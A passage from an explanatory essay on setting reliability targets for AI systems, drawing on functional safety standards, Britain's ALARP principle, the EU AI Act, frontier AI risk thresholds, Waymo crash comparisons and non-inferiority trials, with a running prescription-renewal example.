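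The standards address design faults mainly by prescribing careful development, which includes written requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests. They require more of these as the stakes rise. To reach a given SIL, a function must meet requirements for design quality and redundancy as well as the failure rate in the table.

The car industry puts even more weight on this. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers grade each hazard on three scales:

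- Severity is how badly the hazard could injure people.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

The grades combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D for the greatest risk. Steering that locks at motorway speed would score badly on all three scales, because it could be fatal, people often drive on motorways, and few drivers could recover. The grades involve judgement, and EEWorld Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work* describes separate guidance from SAE, an engineering society, that includes a method and example results.

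An ASIL mostly determines how rigorous the development has to be. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of error handling. At levels C and D, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error. It highly recommends independent parallel systems only at level D.

Automation can make the controllability grade unreliable. Salay and colleagues point out that drivers may stop watching the road when a system steers well, and may lose the skill to take over. Their driving can then become more dangerous even if nothing malfunctions. Salay and colleagues recommended broadening the standard's definition of a hazard, which covered only harm from malfunctions.

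### Methods that don't fit machine learning

Salay and colleagues also checked whether ISO 26262's software methods, as they stood in 2017, suited machine learning. The standard specified 75 methods, 34 of them for individual units of software. About 40% of those 34 didn't apply to learned components at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes helps people follow a program, but a trained model has nothing equivalent.

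Other methods needed adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which reviewers go through the code step by step. Tests that look only at inputs and outputs still worked, and so did fault injection, because a tester can deliberately break a neural network's connections and observe the effect. But most of the highly recommended methods that carried over unchanged were for the lower safety levels, where failures do less harm.

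The lack of a specification was a deeper problem. ISO 26262 depended on engineers being able to write down everything a component should do and check each stage of development against that specification. A learned pedestrian detector has training examples instead, which can't include every pedestrian. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians either, which is a good reason to use machine learning.

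Salay and colleagues suggested using partial rules where possible, such as rejecting any detected pedestrian more than nine feet tall, and adding backup protection for the remaining errors. They advised against training a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because reviewers couldn't divide it into stable parts and assess each one.

Machine learning also makes it harder to separate faults that have rates from faults that don't. A learned model's mistakes come from its design, but developers expect some and measure how often they happen. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) argues that functional safety standards rule out, or strongly discourage, a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. The clinic network could therefore measure a miss rate of 0.2% and still have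 no accepted way to show that the AI's development was sound.

### Newer standards for AI

Standards bodies have started to fill this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), starts from the principle that a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI. It then classifies each use of AI by its connection to the safety function:

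| Usage level | Role of the AI |
| --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system, with automatic decisions possible in the resulting function (B1) or not (B2) |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
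| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can use existing standards to develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple linear model whose settings an expert chose by hand. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are probably in Class II or III. At Level D, developers can use any class of AI and rely on existing ways of reducing risk. At every other level, the report offers no adequate approach for Class III.

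If the clinic network applied this scheme, an AI that approved renewals by itself would be at Level A1. One built on a large language model would probably be in Class II at best.

For Class II, TR 5469 recommends setting out the properties a system should have at each of three stages: collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. Developers choose methods and acceptance criteria for each property, then combine the results into an argument that the risk is acceptable. They can derive a target failure rate from the goal for the whole system and choose a test set large enough to check it. The tests can establish only a statistical upper limit on the error rate, and only if the test data are similar enough to the inputs the system receives in use.

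The report also applies Salay and colleagues' exercise to IEC 61508. It finds that statistical testing carries over to AI. Coding rules work for the software libraries that run a neural network, but are very difficult to apply to the network itself. Mathematical proof is possible for some parts of an AI system, but hardly for the whole. These findings are guidance, because a technical report doesn't set requirements.

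Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) designed for use with existing standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how to use them together. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers complex sensors such as cameras and radar, which can perform poorly even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. Engineers first decide which parts of a vehicle's development can follow ISO 26262 unchanged, then assign additional safety requirements to the AI system.

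For other industries, a more formal successor to TR 5469 is still in draft. ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Work on the first part began in May 2024, and the comment period on the third closed in April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described it as under development in October 2026.

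Some researchers want to extend graded levels to AI agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) outlines a path towards a framework like those of aviation and the car industry, for agents in settings such as power grids and communication networks. It also notes that agents can invent new sequences of actions and that errors can build up from step to step. Both would make it harder to calculate a permitted failure rate, because the calculation starts from a list of hazards and how often each one arises.

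### A separate safety channel

Defenders of severity-based limits respond to many of these difficulties by proposing to keep the AI out of the safety function. A conventional system prevents the accident and meets the SIL, while the AI does the rest of the work and needs no SIL.

Morikawa and Matsubara describe the usual arrangement, in which a monitor checks the AI's outputs or their effects and, when it detects danger, stops the AI or substitutes a safe output. Developers can then treat the AI as ordinary software, but the monitor has to meet the SIL or ASIL that the AI would otherwise have needed. The monitor must also be independent enough of the AI that no single cause can disable both and a fault in one can't spread to the other.

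Flehmig and colleagues designed a system of this kind for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Leaks are dangerous because hydrogen can ignite at concentrations as low as 4% in air. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches that level, but shutdowns are costly and disruptive. The researchers added an AI that estimates a leak's size from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act sooner.

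The AI's average error in predicting hydrogen concentration was nearly twice the sensors' margin of error on data from releases in a rectangular channel. That accuracy may be good enough for an early warning, and the shutdown system works whether or not the forecast is right, so Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to Level D.

That classification is open to question. TR 5469 gives an example of Level C in which an AI technique changes how often a safety system has to act, and these forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer. A wrong forecast could make them more frequent by reassuring operators while a leak grew. If the shutdown system then had to act twice as often, the expected number of accidents would also double, even though the system's probability of failure on demand stayed the same.

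The approach works best when a simple device can detect danger and the system has a safe state to fall back on, such as closed valves. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may be unable to handle images reliably. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on an AI's output can be so restrictive that the AI ends up behaving like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI.

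Prescription renewals have a safe state, because the system can always send a request to a doctor. The clinic network could add a conventional program that checks each patient's record against fixed lists of drug interactions and kidney test limits. If that program missed no more than 0.2% of hazardous requests, it would meet the target by itself, and the AI would need no failure limit.

If the program caught only 90% of hazardous requests, it would leave 100 a year for the AI, which could miss at most two. The AI's limit would be 2% instead of 0.2%, but it would apply only to requests the program had missed. Those could include the hardest ones, such as requests where the warning appears only in a doctor's free-text notes.

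## Reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. This standard is usually called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator that has met a failure-rate limit must therefore still take another cheap precaution if it would prevent more harm. ALARP sets no failure rate in advance, so how reliable an AI system must be depends on which safeguards are available and what they cost.

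### Gross disproportion

The standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) summarises the ruling. The risk goes on one side of a scale, and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it go on the other. An employer may leave out a precaution only by proving a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The judgment, which UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) quotes, adds that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. (UKOPA is an association of British pipeline operators.)

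An earlier UKOPA document, *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), summarises HSE's view of the test as a ratio. An employer can reject a precaution if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 3, the employer has to pay up to $3 to prevent $1 of harm.

The courts haven't given authoritative guidance on how to judge gross disproportion. HSE has no formula, but it publishes rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The factor by which costs may exceed benefits is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

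HSE doesn't let employers use the calculation as their only argument for leaving out a precaution, or to justify falling below established good practice, which decides most cases without any arithmetic. When working out what a precaution costs, employers can subtract direct savings, such as less damage to property, but not indirect ones, such as lower insurance premiums. They also can't argue that they are unable to afford the precaution.

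### Three regions of risk

The ALARP test operates within limits on the risk to any one person. HSE first published this framework in 1988, and HSE says that it still relies on it. The framework has three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
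| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | The operator must make the risk ALARP and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE doesn't usually ask for more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

These figures are guidelines. HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limit came from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

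HSE concedes that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most decisions therefore depend on the ALARP test.

The framework combines three ways of regulating risk because HSE found each flawed when used alone. Cost-benefit analysis sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A strict right to protection pushes regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and very expensive precautions. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. HSE therefore applies the right to protection to the highest risks and mainly weighs costs and benefits for lower ones, using good practice as a guide throughout.

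### A safeguard for the renewal case

Suppose the clinic network's AI misses 2% of hazardous requests, the same share as the human reviewers miss, and that these misses cause one serious harm a year, valued at $1 million. A second check on every request would catch half of the misses. It would cost $8 a request, or $800,000 a year, and prevent one serious harm every two years on average, a benefit worth $500,000 a year.

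Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the network would not buy the check, because doing so would lose it $300,000 a year. Under ALARP, the network has to buy it, because the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.6, which is below all three of HSE's factors. With a factor of 3, it would have to pay up to $1.5 million.

If a third check could halve the remaining misses for the same price, it would avert only $250,000 of harm and cost 3.2 times that amount. The network could refuse the check under a factor of 2 or 3 and stop at a miss rate of 1%. It would have to add the check under a factor of 10, which would bring the miss rate down to 0.5%.

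The right factor depends on how much risk each patient bears. If, to invent two more numbers, the network has 25,000 patients and one serious harm in ten is fatal, then at a miss rate of 2% the average patient has a 1 in 250,000 chance each year of dying because of a missed hazard. That fairly low risk suggests a factor of 2. But a patient who makes one hazardous request a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is HSE's limit for the public and suggests a factor of 10. HSE meant that limit for risks that others impose on people, so it fits patients only loosely. HSE can also require extra protection for particular groups, so the network couldn't rely on the average alone.

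The limits also rule out a program that approves everything. It would give the average patient a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year, which is twice the limit, so no saving could justify it. Under the expected-cost rule, the same program appeared worthwhile if the network valued harm at its own malpractice costs.

ALARP also makes it harder to replace the reviewers with a less reliable AI. The expected-cost rule allowed the AI to miss up to 4.2% of hazardous requests because the network would save $1.1 million a year. If that saving has to be at least three times the cost of the extra harm, the limit falls to about 2.7%, and if it has to be at least 10 times, to about 2.2%. An inspector might reject even those limits, since HSE treats the present situation as the starting point and wants safety standards maintained or improved wherever possible.

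In their study of weld inspection, Di Francesco and colleagues use ALARP to mean the point where cost equals benefit, which leaves out the disproportion factor. They found that a builder should use the hybrid of classifier and inspector if more than 84.5% of welds are sound. Applying a disproportion factor of three to the hybrid's extra expected loss on defective welds would raise that threshold to about 94%.

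Economists can object that the factor wastes money. The clinic network would pay $1.6 million for each serious harm that the second check prevents. If it could prevent one for $1 million by hiring more pharmacists, the same $800,000 would prevent 0.8 serious harms a year instead of 0.5. Part of HSE's answer is that when it considers whether a railway should pay for a safety measure, it can't ask whether the National Health Service would make better use of the money, because that is a question for the government.

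The factor also protects against optimistic estimates. If one miss in 12, rather than one in 20, caused serious harm, the check would be worth its $800,000 cost even without the factor.

Because the test depends on what safeguards cost, an AI system with an unchanged failure rate can stop complying when a safeguard becomes cheaper. If a different AI could do the second check for $1 a request, the check would cost $100,000 in total, and it would be required even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE expects operators to review tolerable risks as new techniques appear, and they may have to do so often when the techniques are AI models.

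HSE already applies the general standard to workplace AI, so employers must assess the risks and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". It plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. It is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles of the three-region framework (HSE, 2025).

### The EU's test for residual risk

The European Union has long argued over whether cost should count at all when reducing risk. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the risks those systems create, and the European Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce those risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because it didn't let providers consider cost or specify how much risk reduction was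 enough. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis.

Their evidence came from European medical device law, which already used the same phrase, "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the European version of the standard, manufacturers then had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for device certifiers reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants told clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

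Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict wording encouraged companies to hide their trade-offs. They think a reasonableness test would bring those trade-offs into the open, but that regulators would also need to provide guidance and the people affected would need a say. Their evidence is about the paperwork, so it doesn't show whether devices became safer or more dangerous under the strict wording.

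The final text of Article 9 of the AI Act, from 2024, is a compromise between the two positions. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Reasonableness appears only in the article's scope, which covers only risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. The article requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" that providers define beforehand, but it gives no values and doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

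In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) reads Article 9 as a version of ALARP, under which providers can stop reducing risk when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. That would be a workable rule, but Article 9 mentions neither cost nor gross disproportion.

Suppose the developer of the renewal AI could halve its misses with a redesign that cost $8 million a year. On Teichmann's reading, the developer could refuse, because the ratio would be 16, which exceeds even a factor of 10. On a literal reading of "technically feasible", it would have to go ahead. A human check at the same price would be easier to refuse on either reading, because the article requires control measures outside the design only "where appropriate". *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a 2026 amendment deferred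 the dates for high-risk systems, so courts may not settle the question soon.

### Limits for frontier AI

HSE's upper limits are what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call risk thresholds, meaning limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses similar limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. For example, one threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. At the time, companies that had set limits had mostly defined them by capability, with extra safeguards once a model could do particular dangerous things.

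A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, and setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. But the company has to estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues describe such estimates as highly unreliable. The company also has an incentive to produce low estimates.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly at an earlier stage. A company would choose a risk threshold, map the ways a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back under. When deciding whether to release a model, the company would rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. The mapping still depends on uncertain estimates of risk, but the company can make them, and outsiders can criticise them, before any release decision.

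Under ALARP, a company just below its threshold would still have to add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues say anyone setting a threshold has to make three value judgements: how much the cost of safeguards should count, how to weigh harms against benefits, and how to deal with uncertainty. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to define thresholds, which is close to how Britain set its limit for industrial disasters.

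Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss ALARP in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They note that if deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer could deploy the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

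The arithmetic doesn't support them if the severity really is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that lowered that probability at all, and the most effective one would be not to deploy the model.

ALARP therefore needs a finite figure for the harm. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At that price, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of £8,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A safeguard that cut the probability of that loss by one in a million would be worth £8 billion, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £80 billion on it. If it cut the probability by only one in a billion, the developer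 would have to spend at most £80 million. The calculation gives little guidance unless someone can tell those two probabilities apart.

### When nobody can estimate the risk or the cost

The ALARP test can often be applied with one number missing. For example, the clinic network may know that the second check costs $800,000 but not how much harm it would prevent. With a factor of 3, the check is required if it averts at least $267,000 of harm a year, or about one serious harm every four years. Doctors may be able to judge whether it would do that without giving an exact figure. If the cost is also unknown, the network can't calculate a threshold for them to judge.

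A developer can make some decisions without numbers. If one safeguard is clearly cheaper than another and works at least as well, the developer should prefer it. HSE also accepts common-sense judgements in place of explicit valuations, and disconnecting a dangerous test system from the internet may cost so little that no calculation is needed. The hard cases are expensive safeguards with uncertain effects, such as delaying a release by a year.

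For these, HSE uses the precautionary principle, which it applies when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur but the consequences and likelihood are too uncertain to evaluate. Assessors assume a credible scenario, which can range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. For instance, they might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it strictly. An AI developer could likewise assume that criminals will get hold of a model and use its most dangerous capability. Assuming a scenario supplies the missing probability, but the answer then depends heavily on which scenario the assessors choose. The missing cost is still a problem, because the United Nations definition that HSE quotes covers only "cost effective measures".

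In older industries, companies can often follow good practice instead of estimating the risk. A factory, for example, has to guard a machine's moving parts however briefly the machine runs. HSE acknowledges that there may be no good practice for new hazards, and Feakins and colleagues say that frontier AI doesn't yet have the established standards that other fields use to derive safety requirements.

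*Edwards* puts the burden of proof on the party that creates the risk, which has to show that the cost of a precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A developer that can't estimate the risk or the cost can't show this, so it has to take the precaution. If the same reasoning applies to every possible safeguard, including delay and cancellation, ALARP becomes almost as strict as the "as far as possible" rule that Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised.

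In ordinary workplaces, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally considers only reasonably foreseeable risks. For example, the owner of a well-built office doesn't have to plan for a severe earthquake. But HSE makes an exception when the consequences would be extreme, so a major chemical plant may have to plan for such an earthquake. Frontier AI would presumably fall under this exception if a catastrophe were plausible at all.

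HSE can also consider a ban when no control measure inspires enough confidence. Such bans are rare, but in 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. Regulators knew that it caused cancer and that industry had alternatives. A regulator deciding whether to ban a frontier AI system might have much less evidence about the harm and the alternatives.

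## Match or beat the human who does the task now

A simpler test, which doesn't require putting a price on harm, is whether the AI does the job at least as well as the people it would replace. In the renewal case, the human reviewers miss 2% of hazardous requests, so the AI may take over once it misses no more than 2%.

The main argument for this rule is that if the AI doesn't do the task, a person who also makes mistakes usually will. Suppose the clinic network has an AI that misses 1% of hazardous requests, but the network spends five years perfecting it before using it. In that time, the reviewers will miss about 50 more hazardous requests than the AI would have, and two or three more patients will be seriously harmed. The rule also stops the network from making patients less safe to save money, which the expected-cost rule allowed with its 4.2% limit.

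### Versions in rail and road safety

French railway engineers call their version of this rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new rail system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. Because the rule compares overall risk, designers can accept more risk from the doors if they reduce the risk of collisions by at least as much.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry set a slightly higher standard for automated cars than matching human drivers. It held that the state should license the cars only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks.

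Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. An automated car could crash less often than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones.

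### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made the best-known case for a low standard. They modelled US road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly automated cars would spread and improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
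| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

These results are stronger evidence for starting early than for the 10% figure. In the early scenario, the cars are already about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035, 25 years before they account for 80% of travel, so most of the lives saved probably come from very safe cars spreading sooner. The argument also depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could improve them just as fast in simulation or with small supervised fleets, the wait for nearly perfect cars would be shorter and fewer people would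 die during it.

Kalra thought the right standard for putting cars on sale was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She worried that a backlash after a single crash could halt the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and says this did not influence the work.

### What the public will accept

Surveys suggest that people want much more than parity. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others judging self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

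Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attributed these partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. The second reason can be sensible, because someone who really is twice as safe as the average driver would double their risk by switching to a car that is only as safe as average.

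Whether regulators should follow such preferences is a separate question. If patients insisted on a fivefold improvement, the renewal AI could miss no more than 0.4% of hazardous requests, and the network would have to turn down an AI that missed half as many as its reviewers do. Kalra's worry about a backlash is a reason to consider the preferences even if they are mistaken, because a system that people reject can't prevent harm. But people's survey answers about imaginary cars may not predict well how they react to real ones.

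### Waymo's crash record

The most extensive comparison so far comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its crash data alongside human crash rates for the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
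| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Injury crashes are 5.6 times rarer than for human drivers, slightly better than the four to five times Liu and colleagues found.

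The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 88 compared with an expected 169, and these crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes that somebody else caused, such as when a robotaxi is hit from behind at a red light. Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment were also rarer, at 9 compared with an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

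The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. The company's researchers give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human rate of injury crashes by nearly half, because a federal estimate suggests that 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

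It also matters whether researchers count crashes or vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate per crash. Waymo therefore counts the vehicles involved in crashes, both for its robotaxis and for human drivers. The company's researchers describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

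Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain most of the difference. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did its own analysis, counting only crashes that a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo lists IIHS among its research partners, but the two used different methods and both found a large reduction in crashes.

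Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, and Waymo's own account shows some gaps. None of its cities has much snow. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo doesn't count the crash, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. The company has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, cite a calculation that showing parity with human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo has driven.

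Before Waymo releases new software, it requires a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to check that process, not to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

### Showing that a system is no worse

An AI and a person can have the same error rate in a test but different rates in the long run. Drug researchers handle the same problem with non-inferiority trials. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they will accept from the new treatment. They then compare the new treatment with the existing one and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If even the worst end of the interval is within the margin, they call the new treatment "non-inferior".

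The term "non-inferior" is misleading, because a non-inferior drug can be worse than the drug it is compared with. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator (FDA), describes a hypothetical drug that is clearly less effective than the old one but still passes the test.

The margin can't be larger than the old drug's whole benefit over a placebo, since a drug that lost all of it would be useless. Regulators usually want a smaller margin. For example, earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, reduced deaths after heart attacks by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA decided that a rival drug, reteplase, could lose no more than half of that benefit, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points. The trial did so, and the FDA approved reteplase.

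Requiring an AI to keep only half the benefit would be far too lax a rule for prescription renewals. The reviewers catch 980 hazardous requests a year that would go through if the network approved everything. An AI that kept half of that benefit could miss 510 hazardous requests a year and cause about 25 serious harms. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns against assuming that when a treatment works very well, it is acceptable for patients to lose a large part of the effect.

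Sweden's MASAI trial used the non-inferiority method to test AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned half the women to AI-supported screening, in which the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

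The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers weighed these cancers against the work the AI would save, and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with double reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the result for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was close to the limit of 1.20 but below it, so the AI arm passed. The true effect could be anywhere from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more, and the observed fall of 12% may be chance. The evidence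 was better that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no more false alarms. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial supports handing most second readings to AI, but not the whole task. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial's size and design in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He also noted that it tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

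The 20% margin would have allowed about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The European Medicines Agency's draft, which covers medicines and not screening software, would forbid the reasoning behind that margin. Under the draft, researchers can't justify a wider margin by expecting the new treatment to have other advantages, and they shouldn't choose a margin just because a trial of practical size could meet it. The FDA is more flexible and may accept a larger margin for a drug with another important advantage. The agencies disagree over whether savings elsewhere can justify extra errors, and the expected-cost rule and the human baseline differ on the same point.

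If the clinic network copied MASAI's margin, it would accept an AI that missed up to 2.4% of hazardous requests. An AI that missed 20 of the first 1,000, the same rate as the reviewers, would fail because the confidence interval for its miss rate would extend to about 3.1%. At that miss rate, it would need about 4,700 hazardous requests to pass, nearly five years' worth. An AI that missed 10 of the first 1,000 would pass in a year, with an upper limit of about 1.8%. In practice, a system often has to be clearly better than people to pass a test that only requires it to be about as good.

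Carelessness can also help a bad system pass. Poor follow-up tends to make two treatments look alike. A drug maker has a reason to avoid this in an ordinary trial, where it hides a real benefit, but not in a non-inferiority trial, where similarity is the result the maker wants. If the clinic network failed to trace patients after their renewals, it would overlook misses by both the AI and the reviewers, and could conclude that the two differed little.

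Standards can also slip over a series of trials, which statisticians call biocreep. If each new version of the AI is allowed to miss up to 20% more than the one before, the third version could miss nearly 3.5%. The network can prevent this by comparing every version with the reviewers' original 2%. But once the reviewers have gone, nobody can check whether people would still miss 2% of the current requests.

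### Which human?

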